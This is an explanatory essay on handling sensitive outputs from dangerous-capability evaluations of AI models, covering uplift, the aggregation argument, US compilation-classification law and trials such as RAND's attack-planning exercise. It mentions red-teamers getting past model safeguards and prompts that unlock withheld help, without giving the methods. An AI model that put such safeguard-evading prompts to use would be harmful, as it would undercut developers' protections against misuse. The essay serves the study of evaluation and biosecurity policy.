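# Handling Sensitive Model Outputs in Dual-Use AI Evaluations

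## What does a dangerous-capability evaluation produce?

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. AI companies run these tests on new models, usually before release, as do government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and outside specialists invited by the companies. The companies use the results to decide how much protection a model needs, and cite them in the reports they publish with it.

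Dangerous-capability evaluations produce a large body of text. To find out whether a model can give dangerous help, evaluators have to ask for it and keep the answers at least long enough to grade them. They then have to decide who may read the text, how long to keep it and how much to publish. Many restrict it heavily, even when each fact in it is already public.

### The basic terms

Knowledge or a tool is dual-use if people can use it for both beneficial and harmful purposes. In biology, the standard example, the same laboratory skills can help someone develop a vaccine or spread a disease. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a small pilot study, calls biotechnology fundamentally dual-use for this reason. Evaluators therefore cannot sort model outputs into safe and dangerous by subject alone.

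The term "information hazard" comes from philosophy. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Because potential spread is enough, even a file on a locked server can count. The definition covers only true information, so it excludes a model's wrong answers, though bad advice can still do harm in other ways.

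Bostrom distinguished several forms of information hazard. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, can be hazardous, and so can a general idea if a capable reader can work out the rest. An attention hazard is a risk created by pointing people towards a dangerous idea, even one that is already in print. Bostrom reasoned that someone who wants to do harm has to search a vast number of possible methods for the good ones, so a hint about where to look saves work.

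Uplift is how much better a person performs with the model than with other available resources, usually an internet search, but organisations use the word differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several senses: RAND, an American research organisation, counts any gain in human performance from access to AI; the UK institute means help to bad actors with harmful tasks; and OpenAI, when it uses the word, tends to mean a change in performance between versions of a model. Two published "uplift" figures may therefore measure different things.

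Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers also call them mitigations, as in the *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose member firms build the most capable models. A helpful-only model is a version without refusal training, so it will try to answer almost anything. Laboratories use it internally or lend it to trusted testers.

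### Benchmarks, red-teaming and trials

In a brief of December 2024 on biological evaluations, the Frontier Model Forum named three main methods.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually marked automatically, that evaluators can give to one model after another. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and compare, and companies rely on them. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the published biological tests of eight AI companies and found that benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The hardest of the common benchmarks is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting problems whose writers tried to make the answers impossible to find online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities.

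In red-teaming, experts play the attacker without a fixed script. They ask a question, read the answer and adjust their next question, often to get past the safeguards or find a risk that nobody had listed. This produces a set of long conversations, and any conversation in which the attack succeeds is a worked example of how to misuse the model.

Trials with human participants measure what people can do with a model's help, while benchmarks measure the model alone. Usually, one group gets the model and the other gets only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a large trial on computer-based tasks. Ten people, mostly from the humanities and social sciences, worked through written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without them. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and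 could program, mostly did one long coding task each, either with or without models. The longest task had a 13-hour limit.

Such a trial produces far more records than a benchmark does. Zhang and colleagues had each participant keep running notes in a fresh document, record a best guess and a confidence rating at intervals, and afterwards write at least a paragraph about where they got stuck and what helped them continue. The platform logged every call to a model. Some trials take place in a real laboratory. The 2025 pilot study asked people with no laboratory experience to carry out a common but complex procedure. Some had ChatGPT and the internet, others had only the internet, and observers watched what they did.

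### One question, from prompt to score

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model can give expert advice on sourdough. This invented example uses a harmless subject to show where the files come from. Its steps follow the practices in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks.

Two professional bakers write 50 troubleshooting questions. One reads: "A rye starter that doubled in four hours last week now rises by only a third and smells of nail varnish. The flour and the feeding times have not changed, but the weather has turned hot. What has gone wrong, and what should the baker do?" The bakers also write an answer key worth four points:

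- the heat has sped up fermentation, so the starter runs out of food between feeds
- throw most of it away
- feed the rest with several times its weight in flour and water
- repeat every twelve hours until it doubles again

Two other bakers check the keys independently, and the team drops two questions on which the experts disagree. That leaves 48.

The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance. The team tries different prompts on a few questions and checks the transcripts for failures unrelated to baking, such as an answer cut off by a length limit. They find that the model does best when the prompt tells it to act as a head baker and reason step by step, so they use that wording for the whole set.

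The model's answer to the starter question attributes the problem to heat, recommends throwing most of the starter away and feeding the rest generously, and then gives a feeding interval of 48 hours. A second model, the auto-grader, compares the answer with the key. Because auto-graders' scores vary a little, the team runs it five times and takes the median, which is three points out of four. As a check, a baker marks a tenth of the answers by hand, and notes beside this one that the interval should be 12 hours, not 48.

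The team repeats the whole test ten times. The model averages 61%, with 70% in its best run, and a group of professional bakers scores 55%. The published report includes those figures, a margin of error and perhaps one sample question. The figures are based on 480 answers and 2,400 automatic gradings.

Nobody would mind if every file from a study about bread leaked. A study of dangerous biology produces the same kinds of file through the same steps, and the evaluators have particular reason to read the highest-scoring answers closely. McCaslin and colleagues recommend reporting the maximum score as well as the mean, since a single dangerous answer could matter even if the typical answer is harmless. The outputs that tell evaluators most about the risk are therefore often the ones they would least want leaked.

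### What is left on disk

The table lists the material left when a study ends, with a rough judgement of how useful each item would be to a wrongdoer if the topic were dangerous. Only trials produce participants' notes.

| Material | In the sourdough study | Value to a wrongdoer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 48 troubleshooting problems | Some: they show which obstacles experts think important |
| Answer keys | Four correct steps for the failing starter | High: short, correct and checked by experts |
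| Transcripts | 480 answers, with the model's reasoning if the team saved it | Mixed: high for the best answers, low for the wrong ones |
| Participants' notes | A beginner's account of what failed and what helped | Some: a map of where beginners get stuck |
| Graders' comments | "Twelve hours, not 48" | High next to the answer they correct |
| Best prompts | The head-baker wording | High: they may work on questions outside the test |
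| Summary scores | 61% on average, 70% at best | Usually little: they describe performance |

The graders' comments are easy to overlook. A wrong answer and a five-word comment may each be of little use alone, but together they can give a reader the right answer. The prompts contain no biology, but they could help someone get more such answers from the model, and a prompt that gets past a safeguard keeps working until the developer fixes the weakness. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that detailed transcripts can reveal both facts about specific pathogens and weaknesses in safeguards.

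Scores are mostly safe to publish. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* puts high-level findings in a public tier, detailed methods in a tier for trusted experts, and specific model vulnerabilities in a private tier. But the Forum makes exceptions for headline findings that confirm a new biological threat, which may be too sensitive to publish, as may the name of a model that is unusually good at giving harmful answers and has weak safeguards. Zhang and colleagues left all operational detail out of their paper and still described the result as a potential attention hazard, because people learn from it that novices with models can do expert-level work.

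### Why evaluators hold answers that users cannot get

One might think a leaked transcript adds little, since anyone could put the same question to the same model. Often they could not.

Evaluators may work with a model that has not yet been released to the public, sometimes with its safeguards off. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many biological evaluations take place after the developer has finished training the model to be useful and before it has added safeguards (tests of the safeguards themselves are an exception). This makes sense because a model that refuses to answer may still be able to, and that ability matters if somebody later finds a way around the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues list what an outside tester may get: a helpful-only model, filters that the tester can switch off, the model's raw reasoning, and in some arrangements the right to train the model further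 on data the tester chooses.

Evaluation teams also do more than casual users to elicit a model's capabilities. Instead of asking once, a team may sample five answers and keep the best, connect the model to scientific databases, break a long task into steps, and have specialists improve the prompts. Some teams add scaffolding, which is software that lets a model plan and use other programs. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that scaffolding can unlock help that the model would otherwise withhold.

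The gap between evaluators and the public is easy to exaggerate, though. Removing safeguards does not always produce better answers. McCaslin and colleagues point to two chemical and biological tests in which an OpenAI model scored higher with its mitigations than without them, perhaps because the extra training that makes a model helpful-only also damages it a little. Ordinary safeguards also may not hold back much. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of the participants with models gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards, though not mentioning an obstacle is weaker evidence than a direct test. The public could not have produced a transcript from a helpful-only model before release, but anyone with the question could probably come close to matching a transcript from a model already on sale with its normal protections on.

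### Restricted answers, public sources

Much of the restricted material restates published science. Some questions in LAB-Bench, another common biology benchmark, ask the model to find errors that the question writers inserted into public laboratory protocols. Ho and Berg observe that a wrongdoer could look up the correct protocol. They describe the questions in a third benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, as textbook-like.

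Some of the secrecy is unrelated to weapons. Tests stop working when their answers get out, and Zhang and colleagues stopped using one public benchmark early after participants found its questions online. Commercial caution is probably another reason. Ho and Berg complain that company reports omit even innocuous details, such as the range of possible scores, and doubt that fear of information hazards fully explains the omissions.

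Evaluators also withhold answers because they think them dangerous, even when the answers are assembled from facts in any university library. Their main defence is the aggregation argument, the claim that a collection of public facts can be more dangerous than the individual facts. This practice can look odd from outside, as in the longest task in the trial by Zhang and colleagues. The researchers based the task on a published scientific paper and gave participants up to two hours to study it. The participants had agreed not to share the study's questions, and the published results contain no operational detail. Very few people may read what the participants and the models wrote about the paper, although the paper itself is public.

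## Why can an output be sensitive when every fact in it is public?

When a scientific paper is in any university library, there is a safety reason to restrict a model's answers about it only if a reader can do more with a good answer than with the paper. The aggregation argument explains how that could happen. It is plausible, though simple arithmetic can make it look stronger than it is. American officials have argued over a version of it since the 1950s, and their rules, court cases and objections are a useful check on it.

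### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument has four premises.

1. Some harmful tasks need many pieces of information at once, and one missing or wrong piece is enough to make an attempt fail.
2. Each piece is public, but a person without training will probably miss some of them, or will find a wrong version and believe it.
3. A model's answer can raise the chance that such a person ends up with all the right pieces together.
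4. For at least some people who want to do harm, lack of information is what stands in the way.

It follows that an answer can make serious harm more likely even though it contains no fact that was not already public.

Whether an output is sensitive depends on the reader as well as the text, since an answer that would greatly improve a beginner's chances of success may not help a professor at all. The claim that lack of information is the obstacle is probably the easiest to dispute, because materials and manual skill can be harder to get than facts. Testing whether models help beginners in this way requires experiments with human participants.

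Even if all four premises hold, they justify restricting a particular transcript only if a wrongdoer could not get an equally good answer just as easily elsewhere, for example from a model already on sale.

Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) make a version of the argument about AI in *No More, No Less*. They accept that the dangerous information clearly exists elsewhere, but they think the main risk is that a model can explain it to anyone step by step, which removes the barrier of a long education. They use this to motivate a technical proposal to limit what a model can compute for a given user, so it is a clear statement of the worry but not evidence for it.

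### What a model can add to public facts

Suppose somebody with no training wants to fix a grandfather clock that has not run for years. Everything they need to know is in library books and on hobbyists' websites, but a model could still help in several ways.

A model could select the relevant information. A book on clock repair may run to hundreds of pages, most of them about clocks other than the beginner's, and the beginner does not know which pages matter. The model could also reject errors. Some websites recommend a household spray lubricant, while repairers insist on small amounts of proper clock oil. A beginner who reads both has no good way to choose between them.

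The order of the steps matters too. The pendulum should come off before anyone moves the clock, and adjusting the tick is pointless until the clock is in its final position. Someone could know both facts and still do the steps in the wrong order.

The model could fit the advice to the user's situation. Suppose a beginner reports that a clock runs for two minutes with an uneven tick and then stops. A book might list twenty reasons for a clock to stop, but the model can identify a leaning case as the likely one.

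Finally, the model could assure the beginner that nothing is missing. Someone who has found nine facts cannot tell whether there is a tenth, and may keep searching or give up. This is the least reliable kind of help, because a model can say that an answer is complete without good reason. Full marks from an expert are much better evidence, and a dangerous-capability evaluation often produces those along with the answer.

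### A worked example with ten facts

Suppose the clock repair needs ten facts, and the beginner, working alone, finds and correctly accepts each one with probability 0.8. If the ten are independent, the chance of having all of them is 0.8^10, or about 0.11.

Now suppose a model raises the probability for each fact to 0.98. The chance of having all ten becomes 0.98^10, or about 0.82. No single fact becomes more than 1.23 times as likely, but the complete set becomes 7.6 times as likely because the small gains multiply. With twenty facts, the chance would rise from about 1% to 67%, a factor of 58.

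A reviewer who checked the model's answer one fact at a time would therefore find ten minor improvements and might pass all of them. This is the best reason to judge an output as a whole.

But the figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumptions behind them. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Success without the model | Success with the model | Ratio |
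|---|---|---|---|
| All ten facts needed, independent of each other | 10.7% | 81.7% | 7.6 |
| Any nine of the ten are enough | 37.6% | 98.4% | 2.6 |
| Unaided, half the beginners are careful and half careless | 30.6% | 81.7% | 2.7 |
| All ten facts are right or wrong together | 80% | 98% | 1.2 |
| The model is confidently wrong about one fact | 10.7% | 8.3% | 0.8 |
| One beginner in twenty can do a hard manual step | 0.5% | 4.1% | 7.6 |

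If the task can still succeed with a single gap, the beginner alone does much better and the model matters less. Many real tasks can, because people see that something has gone wrong and try again. Someone whose clock stops after two minutes has learned something useful. The example fits best where attempts are expensive or where people can't tell why an attempt failed.

Errors also tend to come in groups. Someone who trusts one bad website will probably get several facts wrong, while someone who starts with a good manual will get most of them right. In the table's third row, the careful half of beginners find each fact with probability 0.95 and the careless half with probability 0.65. The average is still 0.8, but the unaided chance of success nearly triples because the careful half often succeed without help. In the extreme case, where a person has either all the facts or none, the model's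 advantage shrinks to 1.23, the same as for a single fact. Multiplying ten probabilities together without checking for independence will therefore probably exaggerate what the model adds.

One confident falsehood can cancel the whole benefit of using the model. Suppose the model is as good as before on nine facts but recommends the spray lubricant, and nine beginners in ten believe it. A beginner's chance of getting all ten facts right is then 0.98^9 × 0.1, or about 8%, which is lower than if they had never used the model. If an expert added a short note to the same transcript correcting the lubricant, the chance would rise back to about 82%.

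The last row adds a practical obstacle. One of the clock's bearings has worn out, and only one beginner in twenty can fit a new one, however much they have read. The model still multiplies the chance of success by 7.6, but the gain falls from 71 percentage points to about 3.5. Whether the multiplier or the percentage-point gain matters more depends on how bad a success would be.

Even this may be too generous to the argument, because it treats skill and knowledge as unrelated. If the one in twenty who can fit the bearing could already find each fact with probability 0.98, the model would change nothing, because the only people it helped to find the facts would be unable to use them. I think this is the argument's most serious weakness when applied to biology, where laboratory skill and knowledge of the literature usually come from the same training.

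### The Nth Country Experiment

The US government once tested how far public sources could take people toward a nuclear weapon. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California had physicists with recent doctorates try to design one from unclassified sources between May 1964 and April 1967. The "Nth" in the name referred to a worry at the time that an unknown number of further countries would get the bomb.

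The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified records, describes how the laboratory ran the experiment. Two physicists began the work, a third joined in 1965, and one of the first two left in 1966. The physicists had to avoid all classified information. They could communicate with the committee monitoring them only in writing, because the managers feared that a raised eyebrow might give an answer away.

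After about three person-years of work, the physicists had a design that the laboratory considered credible. Nobody built it, but one of them later recalled being told that it would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

The physicists had received security clearances at the start. Under US law, any information they produced about nuclear weapon design was "born classified", meaning secret from the moment it existed, regardless of the sources they had used. They therefore could not have shown their design to an uncleared colleague, even one who had read all the same books.

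The Department of Energy released part of the project's summary report in 1995. Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, reports that the department's reviewers removed the entire bibliography of unclassified publications and specific conclusions about whether the design was practicable. According to Burr, the reviewers did not want to increase anyone's confidence in their ability to design a weapon, and he finds it hard to fault their caution.

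The laboratory treated both the physicists' success and their use of only open sources as unclassified. Those facts alone might encourage somebody to try. Burr quotes a similar point from the 1945 testimony of General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project. Groves said the biggest secret was that the bomb had gone off, because the world's scientists learned more from that than they could have from anything else.

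The experiment is good evidence that public sources can be enough for some people to produce a dangerous design, but it is poor evidence about beginners. According to the National Security Archive, the participants were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and a senior weapons designer at the laboratory doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. They also had computer support from the laboratory. Turning a design into a weapon also requires nuclear material that is very hard to get and practical skills that are hard to learn from documents.

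The bibliography is a closer parallel to a model's output than the design itself, which contained years of original work and so is not much like a compilation of public facts. Every title in the bibliography was public, but the people who chose them had produced a design that worked. A reader would have learned which sources they chose and gained some assurance that those sources were enough.

### Compilations in American secrecy rules

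Congress passed a special law for nuclear weapons information, but most other American classification rules come from presidential orders. The current order is *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which President Obama signed. It was still in force in August 2026, when the Information Security Oversight Office, or ISOO (2026), issued a notice on declassification under it.

Under section 1.7(e) of the order, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information*, officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that the items do not reveal separately. That association or relationship must also meet the order's normal standards. Among other things, the government must own, have produced or control the information, and an official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could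 cause. Officials must leave information unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it.

An official who relies on section 1.7(e) therefore has to say specifically what the collection reveals that its parts do not. The order does not give an AI company the power to classify its own transcripts, but the company's evaluators could usefully ask what a transcript reveals that the individual facts in it do not.

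American judges also use a related idea called the mosaic theory. The Department of Justice's *National Security Classification And Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act*, a set of training slides, illustrates both compilation and the mosaic theory with invented examples. In the compilation example, an intern gathers unclassified data on terrorism into one report, and his superiors notice that it reveals harmful trends. In the mosaic example, a records officer is about to release a log of tracking numbers with dates and abbreviated place names. The log is harmless by itself, but a reader could combine it with public information to complete a damaging picture.

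The Department of Justice also publishes a guide to the Freedom of Information Act, the law under which people request government records, and it lists many mosaic cases. In one from 2017, a court accepted the State Department's argument that someone who knew American diplomacy well could look at a gap in an alphabetical list of countries and predict with high confidence which country belonged there. In *CIA v. Sims*, in 1985, the Supreme Court endorsed the general point that a detail that looks trivial to the uninformed may mean a great deal to someone with a broad view.

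The mosaic theory is a poor justification for restricting model outputs made up of public facts. In mosaic cases, the government is protecting a piece of information it still holds from a skilled analyst who lacks only that piece and could assemble the picture alone. The aggregation argument is about facts that are already public, and a novice who could get all of them but could not assemble them.

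The government's wins in court are also weak evidence that its compilations were dangerous, because judges defer heavily to agencies on national security. The training slides quote a 2007 appeals court decision under which an agency needs "little proof or explanation" beyond a plausible assertion that it classified the information properly.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, calls classification by compilation disputed and open to misuse, because it involves even more subjective judgement than ordinary classification. It said this after the US Navy told its classifiers in 2008 to consider compilations more often, given the large volume of data on its networks.

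### Quist's objection

Arvin Quist, a classification officer at Oak Ridge, a US nuclear site in Tennessee, argued in *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991) that officials should not classify a collection made up entirely of unclassified items if the compiler has added nothing of substance.

Quist began from what the Department of Energy's classifiers called the keystone principle, that officials must not divide classified information into parts that are all unclassified. If officials cut a secret photograph into a jigsaw puzzle and released every piece, anyone could put it back together, so they have to keep at least one key piece secret. He therefore reasoned that if a collection of unclassified items reveals a secret, somebody made a mistake earlier. The remedy is to classify the item that gives the secret away. Classifying the collection does nothing, because an adversary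 can collect the same items.

He thought the executive order then in force supported the same conclusion. Like the present order, it covered only information that the government owned, produced or controlled. Unclassified documents are not kept in safes, so the government does not control them in the way that classification requires.

Quist also made an arithmetic argument. Suppose that disclosing one item classified as Confidential, the lowest level, does one unit of damage to national security. Disclosing an unclassified item does none, by definition, so the total damage from disclosing any number of unclassified items is also zero.

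He saw two problems with ignoring this. Secrecy is expensive, and the money is wasted if the adversary can get the information anyway. Officials also lose respect for the whole system when they see it applied to things it obviously cannot protect. A Defense Department committee had made a similar complaint in 1956, when it described classifying such compilations as part of an "attempt to do the impossible".

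Quist made an exception for compilations to which somebody has added substantive value. A clerk could produce a bare compilation, such as a table of distances between cities or an alphabetical list of residents. Adding value takes expertise, such as picking out the reliable data from a larger body for a technical handbook, or commenting on the quality of the evidence in a review article. Officials may classify such a document if the addition is itself classified, or if the addition and the older material together reveal something classified.

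He noted that trade secret law makes a similar distinction. A company can own a trade secret made up entirely of publicly known parts if the combination is unique and gives it a competitive advantage, but a routine combination of common workshop practices does not qualify.

Quist did not count hard work alone as added value. He considered an exception for compilations that took great effort, since one purpose of secrecy is to make an adversary spend resources. He accepted that reasoning for scientific data, which take expertise to produce, but rejected it for clerical labour.

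A later book chapter, also titled *Classification of Compilations of Information*, repeats the analysis and discusses the court case that seems to contradict it most. In *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), a reporter requested the readiness ratings of the Army's 168 major combat units. An Army regulation appeared to make the rating of any single unit unclassified. The trial court ordered the Army to release all the ratings, reasoning that different people could request them one at a time. The appeals court reversed the decision, accepting the Army's claim that the full set had an added sensitivity that the individual ratings lacked.

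The chapter plays down the decision. The appeals court relied heavily on generals' sworn statements that the Army had always treated the ratings as classified, and the Army rewrote its regulation as soon as it refused the request. The supposed added factor was the Army's overall combat potential, which a reader could work out from the individual ratings. The Department of Justice guide describes the case more simply, as one in which the court upheld the classification of a compilation.

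Whichever reading is right, *Taylor* is a poor precedent for restricting collections of published facts, because the ratings were not public. The Army said it would have caught and refused a series of individual requests for them. "Unclassified" means only that officials have not made something secret, and much unclassified material is never published. A federal appeals court recognised the difference between unclassified and public material in 1987, in a case about the Defense Department's lists of technical reports. It accepted that officials could classify a compilation, but sent the case back to the trial court with several questions, including how many of the entries had also appeared in a catalogue available in public libraries.

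### Does the objection apply to model outputs?

Quist's rule depends on the chapter's requirement that officials always assume the recipient of a piece of information is highly qualified in the field and thoroughly familiar with all related unclassified information. For such a reader, the probability of having each of the ten facts is already 1, so the probability of having all ten is also 1. A compilation cannot raise that probability, so Quist is right that there is no point in classifying it.

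The assumption makes sense if the adversary is a foreign state with its own weapons scientists, but not if it is the novice that AI evaluators usually have in mind. If a novice has a 0.8 chance of finding each fact, a good compilation can help a lot.

Quist's sum of zeros also fails for this reader because it assumes that damage adds up item by item. In the clock example, the facts work only in combination, so nine of them do nothing until the tenth makes the clock run. Quist could reply that one of the ten must then be the key piece, and that officials should protect it. This is good advice before publication, but it doesn't help with a biological technique that has been in textbooks for decades, because nobody can withdraw the key piece.

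Quist noted a gap in this arithmetic in a footnote. Officials sometimes leave an item unclassified because the benefits of openness outweigh a small risk, so the risk isn't always zero. Suppose that each of ten items carries one unit of risk and two units of benefit, so that publishing any one of them looks sensible. If the risks add up but every item provides the same benefit, publishing all ten brings ten units of risk and only two of benefit. Much of biology may be like this. Scientists publish a method because it is useful, and few would claim that it could never help anyone do harm.

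Model outputs also often resemble Quist's second kind of compilation, which takes expert judgement, more than his first, which is clerical work such as copying a table of boiling points. A model that works out why a particular attempt failed, rejects a popular but mistaken remedy and puts the remaining steps in order has done something close to an expert's work. If the model reasons badly, the resemblance is superficial, because a fluent answer may contain no judgement worth protecting. The answer keys and corrections that evaluators add are a clearer case of expert evaluation.

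Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance, quoted in both of Quist's accounts, partly supports this view. The Commission generally considers a compilation of unclassified information to be unclassified, but it gives two examples of an additional factor that may be classified: the fact that the information is complete for its intended purpose, and the fact that it represents an official evaluation. A transcript that received full marks from an expert panel has something very similar to both, though a company's panel is not an official body.

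The order of a list can also count as an addition. In a 1978 case that the chapter describes, a researcher asked for the titles of policy studies prepared for the National Security Council, which advises the president. The Council had listed the titles in the order it produced the studies. The court let the government withhold even the unclassified titles, but said it was not ruling out a later request for the same titles in scrambled order.

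Added value does not automatically make an output sensitive. Quist's rule and section 1.7(e) both require somebody to identify the addition and show that it deserves protection. An evaluator therefore has to write down what an answer adds, such as a correction to a common mistake, and ask whether a wrongdoer would be stuck without it. If the output only rearranges a textbook chapter, Quist's objection still applies. Schemes for grading outputs are meant to make these judgements consistent.

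Some of his practical complaints apply equally to AI. He scorned a rule that classified a "substantially complete" list of communications security equipment but left the individual entries unclassified, since it was unclear whether that meant 75% of the items or 95%. The chapter cites a similar problem with missile silos, where the location of one silo is unclassified and the locations of all 500 are classified. Nobody had said how to treat the locations of 23 silos, or 499. Evaluators have the same trouble with partial answers. An output with six of the ten facts is less useful than one with all ten, but there is no natural threshold at which it becomes dangerous, and a reader may be able to find the missing facts elsewhere.

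His warning about credibility also deserves more attention. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* describes most classification decisions as subjective, and says the CIA sometimes overrules the State Department after it approves a document for release. The government at least has written standards, time limits and a procedure for challenging a decision. Private evaluators who rely on the aggregation argument may have none of these, and they could apply the argument to almost any long answer about biology.

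If a collection is useful mainly to beginners, the obvious danger is publishing it, because publication reaches beginners. Theft may add less risk, because people who can break into a well-defended laboratory server, or pay someone else to, may also be able to find expert help. The aggregation argument is therefore a better reason for leaving transcripts out of a paper than for guarding them against a foreign intelligence service. To justify guarding against such a service, evaluators would have to show that an output contains something an expert would also want.

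### Published information and export rules

US export controls restrict the transfer of technical information to foreigners as well as the shipment of goods. The Export Administration Regulations cover goods and technology with both civilian and military uses, and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover weapons. Both largely exempt information that is already published, for example in books, in journals or on open websites. There are exceptions, including one for certain computer files that would let a machine produce a gun.

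The reasoning is close to Quist's. If foreigners can already read something, requiring a licence burdens scholars and exporters without keeping the information from anyone. Espionage law has had a similar limit. Quist quotes an espionage trial's jury instructions, which an appeals court approved in 1978. Under those instructions, military information did not relate to the national defence if the government had made it public and anyone could lawfully obtain it.

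These rules exempt published information regardless of how hard it would be for a beginner to find and assemble. An evaluator who followed them would release any output that restated the published literature, however well the model had organised it. This approach is much easier to apply than the aggregation argument, but it ignores the novice altogether. It is still compatible with Quist's distinction, because the exemption covers only what has been published, not what somebody has newly added. A scientist could send a folder of published papers abroad without a licence, but might need one to send a colleague's unpublished notes on which of the methods work.

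## Do model outputs help people more than public sources do?

Researchers can test the aggregation argument. If a model's answers are worth more than the public facts in them, people with the model should do better than people with only the internet. Anthropic expects a difference because the internet is full of contradictory and misleading information and websites can't help someone in real time when they get stuck, whereas a sufficiently advanced model could do that and point them to reliable sources.

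Evaluators also compare the two groups to estimate marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what existing sources make possible. Even an alarming answer carries no marginal risk if anyone who wanted it could have found something just as good with a search engine.

The results so far depend heavily on the task and the year. In 2023, models made no measurable difference to attack plans. In 2025, they made a large difference to written and computer-based tasks, but at most a modest one in a real laboratory.

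### RAND's planning exercise

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an early test of this kind from RAND. Teams of three researchers played groups planning a biological attack. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios. One had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two models available in the summer of 2023. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per member.

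Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The researchers combined the biology and security scores with a geometric mean, the square root of their product, because an attack needs both its biology and its logistics to work. A plan with scores of 9 and 1 gets 3, while an ordinary average would give it 5.

The teams with models averaged 3.30 and the teams without averaged 3.52. The 0.22-point difference has a p-value of 0.64, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that big nearly two times in three. No plan reached the range the researchers called satisfactory.

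Twelve teams is a small sample. Mouton and colleagues calculate that they could have detected a difference of about one point, which is large given that the internet-only teams averaged 3.5. To detect a difference of 0.22, they would have needed ten times as many teams. The exercise is decent evidence that the models of 2023 did not transform attack planning, but it was too small to rule out that they helped somewhat.

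Who was on a team seems to have mattered more than whether it had a model. The researchers added three more teams, all with models, outside the main comparison. Two of them knew little about biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last of the 15. The third team was skilled at getting past models' safeguards, and its plan scored highest, at 5.24. But judging from the chat logs and later discussions, its members seem to have done well by reading academic papers carefully, with little help from the model. Their score is also a bit high because the experts did not formally discuss their plan. Those discussions lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average, and with a drop of that size, the team's plan would not have come first.

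RAND's exercise tested only two models, both with their normal safeguards on, and one refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web. The results may also not apply to restricted transcripts, because evaluators often hold answers from models without those safeguards.

Users' own impressions were a poor guide to how much the model helped. One team reported that it had "been successful getting the information" it needed from its model, but its plan scored lowest of the twelve. Anyone who judges an output by how helpful it feels could also overestimate its value.

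OpenAI got a similar result at around the same time. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that in OpenAI's evaluation with 100 participants, GPT-4 improved accuracy at most mildly compared with the internet, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

### "Unfortunate" and "harmful" outputs

Mouton and colleagues also read all the conversations between the teams and the models. They called an output "unfortunate" if it was potentially problematic or contained inappropriate material, and reserved "harmful" for outputs that could substantially increase the risk a malicious actor poses.

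The researchers described four of the more problematic outputs and classified all four as "unfortunate". These outputs generally mirrored material that was easy to find online, such as public health pages and journal articles. The researchers saw no output that gave a team critical information of real benefit. They were confident enough in this judgement to print excerpts, after editing the prompts to hide how the teams had got past the safeguards.

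The two RAND labels are useful because they separate a text's subject from what somebody could do with it. A reviewer who sees the name of a disease and a list of steps may want to restrict access to the file immediately, but to apply the labels, the reviewer has to consider what the steps would add to public sources.

Finding the same information online doesn't fully answer that question. In one of the four cases, the model had reduced detailed published protocols to a few simple steps with a short explanation of each. According to the aggregation argument, that kind of selecting and ordering could help a beginner, and a reviewer who only checks whether each step appears online will miss it. The teams with models wrote no better plans, which is better evidence that this output was harmless, but that comparison could miss any effect smaller than about a point.

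Some developers still rely only on reading the outputs. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of medium-sized open-weight models, describes a test in which evaluators removed the models' safeguards and read their answers about certain weapons. None of the answers was enough on its own for someone to make a weapon at home, and none added anything to what was available on the web. The first criterion is closer to the aggregation argument because it treats the answer as a whole. But the evaluators compared the answers only with text on the web, and a person who cannot find or recognise the right web page might still do better with a model's answer.

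### Novices at a computer

The trial by Zhang and colleagues had a very different result from RAND's. Its participants had much better models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They could use several at once and check one against another. The control group could search the web but had to avoid the AI summaries above the search results.

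Zhang and colleagues found that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% across eight sets of tasks (odds ratio 4.16, 95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Ten mostly non-technical participants did the six sets of written questions, and 47 who could program did the two coding sets.

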